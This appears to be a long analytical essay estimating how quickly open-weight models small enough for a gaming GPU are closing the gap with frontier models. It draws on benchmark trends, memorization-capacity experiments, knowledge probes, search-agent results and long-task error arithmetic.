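The article attributes the jump from 14 to 33 to sparse mixture-of-experts models, specifically gpt-oss-120b. A dense 70B model at 4 bits makes the laptop read about 40 GB of memory for each token, which limits it to 8 to 12 tokens per second. gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, so it runs at 40 to 60 tokens per second. It is also a reasoning model, unlike the three models before it, and reasoning must account for part of the gain. How much came from each matters for gaming cards, because they have fast memory but little of it and so benefit less from sparse designs than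 from better training.

The second jump came in April 2026. Qwen3.6-27B scored 46, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, released two days later, scored 47. At 4 bits, the Qwen model takes 15 GB and fits on a 24 GB card. The DeepSeek model has 284 billion parameters and takes 81 GB even with most of its weights at about 2 bits. So a laptop with four times the memory of the largest gaming card could run a model only one point better. Quantization may erase that lead, because Artificial Analysis tests models at full precision, and the article estimates that 4-bit versions lose 1 to 3 points and that DeepSeek's 2-bit version loses slightly more.

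#### The projection to 2027

The article calculates that the score doubled every 10.7 months and projects a score of roughly 75 by May 2027. These two numbers don't fit together. Another 12 months at that rate would give

47 × 2^(12/10.7) ≈ 102

which is more than the index allows, since it stops at 100. To reach only 75, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about 18 months. The calculated rate also depends heavily on the starting point. From the score of 16 in October 2024, the doubling time is about 12 months, and from the mistaken 14 in March 2025 it is 8.

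When a model's score doubles, that doesn't mean its capability has doubled, either. A model that goes from 10 to 20 percent may have learned only some of the easier tasks, while one that goes from 45 to 90 percent has to do most of the hard ones. The gap between two models also depends on which tasks are in the test, and could be 5 points on one test and 50 on another.

Later results offer a limited check on the trend. The model-hosting company Qubrid lists a score of 38 for Qwen3.6-27B on version 4.1.1 of the index, eight points lower than on version 4.0. Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 52 on version 4.1.1 in August, one point behind GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). At the laptop trend's doubling time of 10.7 months, the score would have risen from 38 to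 about 48, so models of this size improved somewhat faster than the trend.

The scoring method then changed again, and Qwen3.8-27B now scores only 20. Even the small update from version 4.1.1 to 4.2 lowered MiniCPM5-2B's score from 23 to 15 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model released in May 2027 will probably never get a version 4.0 score, so nobody will be able to check the projection of 75 directly.

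### The gap between open and closed models

The best open-weight model of any size is always at least as good as the best one that fits on a gaming card. So if open-weight models in general are falling further behind closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service, models that fit on a gaming card are unlikely to be catching up.

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and frontier models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best frontier model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, up from an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

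Four months is a generous estimate for open models because the method counts an open model as having caught up if there is at least a 5 percent chance that it is the better one. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

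Epoch's data also include Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model small enough for a gaming card, which came out in February 2026 and has an ECI of 145. That is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142, February 2025) and o3 (147, April 2025). By this measure, the Qwen model was 10 to 12 months behind the frontier, near the top of Epoch's earlier range for a single card. Given the uncertainty in its score, the lag could be anywhere from about 6 to 13 months.

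Open-weight models trail closed models by more on tests that developers can't see. A comparison of 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private, measured how long it took an open-weight model to reach a given score after a closed model first did. The gap was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. On both kinds, it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since.

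Tuning for public tests would explain the difference, but faulty hosting may be another cause. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and some of these companies run open models with subtle faults that lower the models' scores. If the private results are about right, a model on a gaming card should be at least 8 to 10 months behind on unfamiliar tasks.

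User votes show a similar reversal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best closed model's lead over the best open model on the Arena leaderboard (formerly LMArena) fell to 7 points in August 2024 but was back up to 49 in March 2026. Under the usual rating formula, a 7-point lead means winning 51 percent of votes and a 49-point lead means winning 57 percent, so users still preferred the open model's answer in about 43 percent of comparisons.

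*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic work) and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. It finds that this time has roughly halved with each era. The gap was 8.5 months for reasoning. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Unlike most other comparisons, this one uses agentic tests for the agentic era, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE.

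Their result conflicts less with the others than it seems to, because open models can match the first model of an era sooner while the frontier moves on even faster. Cloutier and colleagues say a frontier lab jumps ahead at the start of each era and others then work out how it did so, which fits the swings in Epoch's single-card data. They also warn that developers can raise their scores on public tests by training on tasks that closely mimic them. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work.

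On balance, the gap between open and closed models probably grew between early 2025 and the spring of 2026. Only the study by Cloutier and colleagues extends into the second half of 2026, and it stops in August, before several strong small models came out.

### The lag on agentic tests

Models that run on one card can be compared directly with older frontier models on a few agentic benchmarks. Qwen reports that Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, scored 77.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored about the same in September 2025, seven months earlier. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.3 percent, the same as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of five months.

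Other comparisons show longer lags. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and a year later Inkling 2 Mini's developer reported 79.2 percent for that model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen reports 73.0 percent for Qwen3.8-27B and 78.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, which was six months old by then. The lag on public agentic tests ranges from about five months to more than a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Nearly all of these scores come from the developers of the small models.

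The newest tests suggest a larger gap. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from a company that makes coding agents, compares several models on two versions of Terminal-Bench. On version 2.1, Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 88.3 percent, close to Claude Fable 5.1's 91.4 percent. On version 4, Kimi K3 scored 21.5 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent.

Qwen3.8-27B falls even more sharply, from 73 percent on version 2.1 to 6 percent on version 4.0. It scores four-fifths as high as Fable 5.1 on the older version and about a ninth as high on the newer one, though different organisations ran the tests. Some widening is natural because the newer version is harder and the easy tasks are gone. But the older version makes small models look closer to the frontier than they are on difficult work.

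### How fast the size needed for agentic work has fallen

The same benchmarks can give a rough halving time for the number of parameters that agentic work requires. The method is to fix a passing score, find the smallest open-weight model known to reach it at each of several dates, and divide the elapsed time by the number of times the model size halved. Unlike density, this method doesn't require a reference family of models.

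The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next delivers solid coding performance in a compact package* reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80B model released at the start of February 2026, scored above 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3.5-27B, released later that month, scored 75.0 percent. The first model in the series to pass 76 percent was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which scored 76.2 percent in February. Qwen3.6-27B also passed 76 percent in April, which Alibaba Cloud advertised as a 27B model beating one almost 15 times its size.

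Terminal-Bench provides two more series of scores. On version 2.0, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 52.5 percent and Qwen3.5-27B scored 41.6 percent. Two months later, Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.3 percent. For version 2.1, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) lists 81.0 percent for the 753B GLM-5.2, which dates from about June. Qwen3.8-27B, released on August 14 according to Qwen, scored above 70 percent.

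After each of these drops, the smallest passing size hardly fell further. The smallest model known to pass in late November was Inkling 2 Mini, with 26.4 billion parameters, barely smaller than the 27B models that passed months earlier. The halving time therefore depends mainly on when the measurement ends. The last column of the table runs to November 20, 2026, and assumes that Inkling 2 Mini would also pass on Terminal-Bench 2.0, since it scores 71.6 percent on version 2.1.

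| Test and passing score | Starting model | First 27B model to pass | Halving time up to that model | Halving time up to November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 70% | 80B, February 2026 | February 2026 | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| SWE-bench Verified, 76% | 397B, February 2026 | April 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | 2.3 months |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 50% | 397B, February 2026 | April 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | 2.3 months |
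| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 70% | 753B, June 2026 | August 2026 | 2 weeks | 1.1 months |

The halving times of two or three weeks are too short to be a real rate of progress. If they continued, a model with fewer than 100,000 parameters would do the same work within a year. They arise because developers release only a few sizes. Qwen's open-weight releases in August, for example, were a 2.4-trillion-parameter model and the 27B model, with nothing in between. When a new generation becomes good enough to pass, the smallest passing size drops from hundreds of billions of parameters to 27 billion in one step, and stays there until somebody trains a much smaller model that can also pass.

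The longer-run figures, from about one to six months, are more plausible but still very uncertain. They cover nine months at most, and the four rows depend on only seven models, five of them from Alibaba, and on a single large drop in size. The starting models also may not have been the smallest able to pass. Qwen3.5 has a 122B version, and if it could reach 50 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the November figure in the third row would be about four months instead of 2.3. But any model well below 26B that passed before November would make the true halving times shorter.

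Small differences in score can also change the measured delay. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B differ by 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is six of its 500 tasks. If the passing score had been 75 percent instead of 76, the 27B model would have passed in the same month as the 397B model, and the measured delay would have been almost zero.

For much smaller models, the estimated halving time depends on the benchmark. MiniCPM5-2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, came out six months after Qwen3.5-4B and beat it on SWE-bench Verified, which implies a halving time of about ten months or less. But it scored much lower than Qwen3.5-4B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which implies a longer halving time.

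#### What happened at a fixed size

Comparing models of the same size is a safer way to measure improvement. Qwen3.8-27B came out 16 weeks after Qwen3.6-27B and has the same number of parameters. In Qwen's tests, the score rose from 63.4 to 73.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 53.5 to 61.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro. It also rose from 13.3 to 42.2 percent on DeepSWE and from 10.6 to 20.4 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of difficult agentic tasks.

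Some of this may be tuning, but scores improved on many tests at once, including several new ones. This is good evidence that the same card can do much more agentic work than it could a few months ago. We can't convert the improvement into a halving time without knowing how large a Qwen3.6 model would have to be to get the same scores.

Developers have also found ways to get more out of the same memory. Inkling 2 Mini stores 24 layers but passes each token through 48 layer steps, because it runs its middle layers three times. The repetition takes more time but no extra storage for weights. An engineer at Thinking Machines, quoted by Botmonster Tech, says the extra depth seems to help especially with coding. Thinking Machines also removed two-thirds of the model's experts midway through training, then trained the rest on the output of a larger Inkling model. Both techniques suit a gaming card,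 but the second requires someone to build the larger model first.

#### How contamination affects the rate

Contamination, in which test tasks or their solutions end up in the training data, makes the required model size appear to fall faster than it does. SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs from public code repositories, where the fixes are also public. The developers of a small model released in November have had more time to train on those fixes, or on very similar tasks, than the developers of a large model released in February. The small model can therefore reach the same score without being as capable.

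A related problem is that tests distinguish models poorly near their ceiling. The two 27B Qwen models differ greatly on DeepSWE but score 77.2 and 77.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so similar scores there aren't good evidence that a 27B model equals a 397B one. Qwen3.5's two sizes scored 11 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the third row of the table is better evidence than the second.

Newer tests should be less contaminated, but they have even fewer results. Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 21.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.1, almost the same as the 21.5 percent that Cognition reported in September for Kimi K3 on version 4. The size needed to reach 20 percent probably fell by less than the 80-fold in three months that these scores imply, because few other open-weight models had published scores in September, and a much smaller one than Kimi K3 could probably have reached 20 percent then. The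 two scores also come from different versions and testers. Nanbeige4.3-33B's 30 percent on version 4.0 also exceeds Kimi K3's score, which suggests that specialised training for terminal work matters more than size on this test.

The six-month halving time is the most cautious estimate in the table, and even at that rate the required size falls fourfold in a year. At 2.3 months it would fall about 37-fold. Six months is the better starting point for a projection because contamination and the choice of starting models mostly push the estimates toward faster progress. The Densing Law's 3.5 months lies within the range, but the data points are too few and too weak to confirm it for agentic work.

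## Storage theory and recall probes: what cannot be compressed

If the required size halved every six months, work that now takes a 27B model would need fewer than 1B parameters in two and a half years. Some of the information a model stores can't shrink that way. A model can add two numbers it has never seen together, so it needs to store only the method. But it can't work out the year a particular university opened, so it must either store the year or look it up.

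The space a fact needs depends on how many answers were possible. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A founding year that could fall anywhere in a 500-year span takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512. Now suppose a model has to answer N unrelated questions, each with T equally likely answers. There are T^N possible answer keys, and the model needs a different setting of its parameters for each one. With P parameters of b bits each, it has at most 2^(bP) settings, so

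bP ≥ N log₂ T

Better training can't remove this limit. A model can store slightly less by learning regularities, such as that a university is more likely to date from 1960 than from 1560, but it still has to store whatever those regularities don't predict.

### How many bits a parameter holds

The limit is the most a model could store, and only experiments can show how much it does store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and the employer's city. They chose the details at random, so knowing about one person didn't help in guessing about another. Excluding the name, each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information.

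They trained models with 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters on these biographies alone, showing each fact 1,000 times in varying words. They measured how much probability each model gave to the correct details. A model that gives the right birth city a probability of 1 has stored all the bits of that fact, and one that does no better than a random guess has stored none. The total peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. The number and width of the layers made little difference. After some further training, the models could also use the facts to answer questions, so they had learned more than the wording.

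Capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. At 100 appearances, models stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge when seven-eighths of the training text was junk. Marking the start of the useful text with something like a website's name reduced that loss to a factor of two.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a list of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence 704. After training, they calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down the same sequences with the model's help, and counted that reduction as what the model had stored. As they added sequences, the amount stored grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32 bits per parameter instead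 of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused.

Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits probably arises because Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also had to learn the English sentences around them. But results also differ between experiments of the same kind. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and a different family of models, and found only 0.78 bits per parameter.

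The table applies these results to a 30B model, about the size that fits on a gaming card. This is a long extrapolation, because the models used to measure capacity had at most about 0.5 billion parameters.

| Experiment | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 108 billion bits (13.5 GB) |
| Biographies, 1,000 showings (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 60 billion bits (7.5 GB) |
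| Biographies, 100 showings (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 30 billion bits (3.8 GB) |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 | 24 billion bits (2.9 GB) |

All four capacities are large compared with what people usually mean by general knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A 30B model could hold that much even at the lowest rate in the table, though it would have less room for anything else. At 2 bits per parameter, a frontier model the size of Qwen4-Max could hold 4.8 trillion bits, 80 times as much as the 30B model.

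Factual capability per parameter also has limited room to grow, because a model stored at 4 bits per parameter cannot hold more than 4 bits of facts per parameter. That limit is one doubling above 2 bits, or about two and a half doublings above the 0.7 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li's models kept after quantization to 4 bits. At the Densing Law's rate of one doubling every 3.5 months, factual capability would reach the limit within nine months, even starting from 0.7 bits.

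### What released models remember

Commercial and downloadable models learn from messy web text, and their developers don't aim to fill them with facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* measures what such models recall. Bojie Li of the AI assistant company Pine AI published it in April 2026 and has since revised it. Its test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. Many of the harder ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or ask for a computer scientist's field and one example of their work. Li left out questions that a model could answer by applying a rule.

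Six models, from a 0.5B Qwen model to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, define the tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The top tier holds questions that none of the six could answer. The second model has 7.6 billion parameters, the third 32 billion and the fourth 235 billion, so the third tier roughly marks the facts that a model on a gaming card can recall but a much smaller one can't. "Who composed the ballet *Giselle*?" is in the second tier. A question about the founding year of National Pingtung University of Education is in the fourth, which means the 32B model didn't answer it correctly.

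Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 0.135 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = α log₁₀ N + β

A is the average score over the seven tiers and N the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, and the line explains 91 percent of the variation in scores. A model the size of Qwen4-Max should therefore score about 29 points higher than one the size of Qwen4-35B-A3B.

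A mixture-of-experts model still needs space to store facts. In Li's data, a model's total parameter count predicts its recall better than its active parameter count does. That fits an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which dense models stored only 1.3 times as much as models of the same total size with 32 experts, which used under 9 percent of their parameters at a time. The lookup table in Qwen4-35B-A3B might store facts without taking up GPU memory, since it can stay on disk. If its 22 billion parameters store facts as well as ordinary ones do, they add 44 billion bits.

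#### The test against release dates

If models were packing more facts into each parameter, a new model should beat an older one of the same size. To check, Li added the release date to the fit, using 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026:

A = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

Under the Densing Law, 3.5 months of progress should be worth as much as doubling N. The fit without dates gives β₁ = 0.149, so β₂ should be about

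0.149 × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5 ≈ 0.013

or 0.0129 before rounding. That would be a gain of about 15 percentage points a year at constant size. The measured value is 0.0013, a tenth as much, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. It is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The data don't rule out slow growth. Taken at face value, 0.0013 means that facts per parameter double in about three years, and the top of the interval means they double in about 14 months. Either rate would be much slower than the Densing Law's.

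Newer models may decline to answer more often, but this is unlikely to explain the flat trend among open-weight models. The current scoring counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so growing caution could hide growing knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 21.5 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet and declined 85 percent of the questions in the fifth tier, up from 15 percent. However, the first version of the test took points off for wrong answers, which favours cautious models, and its results showed no growth either.

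A flat trend also doesn't prove that growth is impossible. Developers have put most of their effort into reasoning and code, and may not have tried to store more obscure facts in small models. The junk-text experiment suggests that cleaner or better-labelled training data could raise recall, at least until a model reaches its capacity.

### What the replication changed

In a LessWrong replication of the first version of Li's paper, Benjamin and Lawrence found the biggest problem in the scoring. Each wrong answer subtracted a point, so a small model that guessed a lot could score below zero on the hard tiers. Li's paper said these scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. Without that floor, the average for models below 1B fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while the average for models above 500B fell only from 0.57 to 0.51.

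Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, whose names often belonged to more than one computer scientist. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

These problems mattered most for Li's best-known result, his estimates of the size of closed models. He had put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. With the scoring and the questions corrected, the same method gave about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence don't believe that number either, and take the difference as a sign that the method is unreliable for estimating model size. Li's revision drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 questions and gives wide ranges, such as 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

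The results that matter for gaming cards held up. Recall still rose by about 15 points with each tenfold increase in model size. The effect of release date stayed within 0.004 a month of zero when Benjamin and Lawrence allowed for differences between developers and model families, left out reasoning variants, or removed the open-weight models that define the tiers. For mixtures of experts, total parameters remained a better guide to recall than active parameters, though they think the original comparison exaggerated this advantage because most of the models had similar numbers of active parameters.

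### Facts and procedures

Li explains the flat trend by dividing a model's parameters into three shares:

N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling

The first share of the parameters stores facts. The second holds procedures, such as reasoning, following instructions and using tools, and the third holds the grammar and vocabulary of languages. Under this split, better training shrinks the second and third shares but not the first, so progress per parameter must slow as facts take up more of the model. How much it slows depends on the size of the factual share, so the projections will need an assumed value for it. The split is an idealisation, since nobody has shown that separate parameters do these jobs, and the same parameters may well do several.

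Other benchmarks support the general distinction. Li found that, at constant model size, scores rose by 2 percentage points a month on GPQA-Diamond, which needs a lot of reasoning, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, and 0.6 on MMLU. Scores on SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, rose by only 0.03 points a month, though that figure rests on ten models. A flat trend on obscure facts doesn't refute the Densing Law for reasoning or code, despite Li's heading, "Densing Law Falsification", but it shows that no single doubling time can apply to everything a model does.

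Experiments also suggest that factual recall depends on model size more than coding ability does. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute. For a given amount of compute, the models that did best on factual questions were larger, and trained on less text, than those that did best on code.

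The difference might have come from the training mix, which was 58 percent factual text and 20 percent code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the mix at their lowest level of compute. Factual questions still needed larger models than code did at the same share of the text, but the best model size for code also rose as they added more code. A model trained mainly for programming may therefore need more parameters than the simple split suggests. The gap between code and facts was wider when they looked only at Python. They suspect that small models compress rarer programming languages less well, which would make knowledge of those languages behave more like a store of facts.

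### How much an agent needs to know

For agentic work, the important question is how much of a frontier model's extra knowledge an agent would use. An agent fixing a bug can read the code and often the documentation too. It needs to know the programming language and the common libraries, but those appear so often on the web that even fairly small models learn them. Most of the facts that only a very large model holds are more like the founding year in the fourth tier.

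Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed building models around this idea, and calls such a model a "cognitive core". His post, quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, describes a model with a few billion parameters that sacrifices as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for capability. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that today's models are large mainly because their training text is poor, and that most of their capacity goes into remembering it. He thinks a billion-parameter model trained on much better text could reason well, recognise what it doesn't know and look it up.

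Karpathy's figure of a billion parameters is a guess about a model some 20 years from now. When Patel asked why the model shouldn't be even smaller, Karpathy answered that it should surely take at least a billion parameters to do something interesting. He also said that a model needs some basic knowledge to think, because one that had to look up everything could not reason in its head.

Looking things up doesn't always require an internet connection. English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024, which is less than 30 GB of plain text and fits on a modern disk. A gaming PC could search a local copy, but it would need a connection for the latest documentation or news.

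#### Why search may not be enough

An agent can search only for something it has thought of. Suppose a program fails because a library changed a default setting between two versions. A programmer who has seen this before checks the version first. A model that doesn't know such changes happen may spend an hour rewriting correct code, even though one search would find the release notes.

The blogger Sean Goedecke suspects, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, that models learn a method of reasoning from many concrete cases, as people do. If so, removing the cases might remove the method. He also cites Anthropic research in which larger models had more abstract concepts, such as "animal" as well as "dog", and reasoning may depend on those. Both points are plausible, but neither gives a minimum size, and a 30B model has room for a great many cases.

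Small models may also fail to detect gaps in their knowledge. When Google's smaller Gemma models couldn't answer one of Li's harder questions, they gave a wrong answer 89 to 97 percent of the time instead of declining. An agent that behaves this way would rarely search. But developers can change this behaviour with training. GPT-4.1-mini gave a wrong answer in at least 98 percent of such cases, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the small versions of GPT-5.

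#### Experiments with small models and search

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports the most pessimistic experiment, which gave models with 0.36 to 8 billion parameters Wikipedia passages along with each question. In the main test, every question came with a passage that contained the answer. Even so, a 7B model correctly answered only 14.6 percent of the questions it had failed without help, and it now failed 42 percent of those it had previously answered correctly.

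This probably understates what the models can do. Pandey's collection covered only about 2 percent of Wikipedia, yet 76 percent of the questions had a passage containing the answer. He chose passages by looking for the answer's words, so many of them probably mention the right year or name in an unrelated context. A model that ignores such a passage, or says that it doesn't answer the question, is behaving sensibly. The models were also older and had no special training in using retrieved text.

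Small models do much better with that training. On GAIA, a set of questions that require searching and several steps of reasoning, developers have reported these results:

- The 4B model in *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (2025) scored 68.9 percent, against 53 percent for two older 32B search agents.
- *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports 69.9 percent for a 3B model that wasn't built only for search.
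- *LiteResearcher* (2026) reports 71.3 percent for a 4B model on the text-only questions, level with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 71.2 percent.

*AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) describes another 4B agent, which beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 4.5 points on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. So a model that leaves most of a gaming GPU's memory free can match a frontier model from a few months earlier at this kind of work. This is strong evidence that search can replace a lot of stored knowledge when the task is to find a fact.

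It is much weaker evidence about other agentic work. The questions in GAIA and BrowseComp make it obvious that the agent has to look something up, so they don't test whether it would realise this by itself. A coding agent with the same search tools could still miss the changed default. The developers also ran the tests themselves and trained their models for this type of task.

Search also takes up memory. A BrowseComp question often requires reading more than 20 pages, and LiteResearcher's 4B model frequently filled its 128,000-token context before finding the answer. It scored 20.3 percent without a memory system and 27.5 percent with one. The smaller model's weights take up less of a gaming card's memory, but a larger KV cache for the pages it reads uses some of the space saved.

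## Controlled size comparisons: does agentic work need a minimum size?

The 4B search agents show that a small model can do one kind of agentic work well. They leave open whether other kinds have a minimum size, meaning a parameter count below which a model cannot do the work however well its developers train it. People who say that agents need large models could mean any of these:

- There is a hard minimum, which no improvement in training can lower.
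- There is a minimum at any given time, but it falls as training improves.
- The minimum depends on the task, and rises with the number of steps and the range of situations the model has to handle.

A fixed minimum size would matter to the owner of a gaming card only if it were above roughly 60B parameters, about the most that 32 GB can hold at 4 bits. If the minimum falls over time, the owner just has to wait. If it also depends on the task, models that fit on the card will handle short, narrow jobs well before long, varied ones, so no single number will describe the lag.

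A hard minimum size is much easier to disprove than to prove. A single small model that succeeds rules out any hard minimum above its own size, but if every existing small model fails, a better-trained one might still succeed. Model size does limit how many facts a model can store, but this sets a hard minimum only for recall.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Long tasks are hard even for a model that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability p^t. Its horizon length, the number of steps at which its chance of an error-free run falls to s, is

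H = ln s / ln p

| Chance of getting a step right | Horizon length at 50% success | Horizon length at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that short tests understate the value of larger models. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right scores almost the same on a single-step test as one that gets 99.9 percent right, but the second can work about ten times as long.

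The same arithmetic can make a gradual decline look like a minimum size. A model with p = 0.99 completes a 200-step task 13 percent of the time, and a model with p = 0.97 completes it 0.2 percent of the time. Someone who tested only 200-step tasks would probably conclude that the weaker model can't do them at all, even though it gets 97 percent of steps right.

#### What recovery changes

Agents can often notice and repair their mistakes. If a model repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting damage, the chance that a step ruins the task falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). A model with p = 0.99 that repairs 90% of its errors therefore has a horizon of about 693 steps, the same as a model with p = 0.999 that repairs none. In coding, error messages and failing tests make many mistakes easy to notice, so teaching a small model to recover from errors may be easier than teaching it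 to avoid them.

Checking the work partway through can help even more. A model with p = 0.95 completes a 100-step task in one attempt about 0.6 percent of the time. If every attempt runs to the end, it needs about 169 attempts on average, or 16,900 steps. Splitting the task into ten parts, with a reliable check after each part and a retry of any part that fails, cuts the average to about 167 steps. Retrying suits a gaming card because its owner can leave it running all night.

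Neither method works when an action is irreversible, such as a payment, or when nothing reveals the error. For example, an agent that misunderstands the user's request can write code that passes every test but does the wrong thing.

### Following a plan without losing track

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how well models carry out a plan, separately from how much they know or how well they plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they sent one word, and the model had to look up that word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. They ran 100 sequences on Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without reasoning first.

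All the models except the two 4B ones got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of being error-free after 15 turns. A model with constant per-step accuracy would need to get only about 95 percent of steps right to match that. Larger models lasted longer in both families, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. The researchers didn't fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

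This is good evidence that size helps with more than storing facts. Sinha and colleagues separately tested looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers, and the models did both almost perfectly over many turns. Most errors came from having to keep the total up to date at the same time. Taking a majority vote among many answers from Gemma 3 12B helped only a little and didn't make it as reliable as a larger model.

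#### The effect of past errors

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on, so p was not constant. The growing length of the text explained part of this. To look for another cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and explain it by the fact that language models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, so a history full of errors makes further errors more likely.

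Larger models handled long texts better, but size did not help them cope with past errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was correct, but they got worse when it contained errors, just as the smaller models did.

The Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning when they reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. The Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, still self-conditioned. Hiding all but the latest turns also helped, but that works only when the agent no longer needs the older ones.

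Reasoning also mattered more than size over the range tested. All of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, including the 4B ones, could reliably handle two words per turn with reasoning, but none could without it. At ten words per turn, larger models again lasted longer.

In another test, the model received all the words at once and had to reach 80 percent accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, could handle no more than six words. Its reasoning version, R1, handled over 100. GPT-5 handled 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, so reasoning models still differed widely in 2025.

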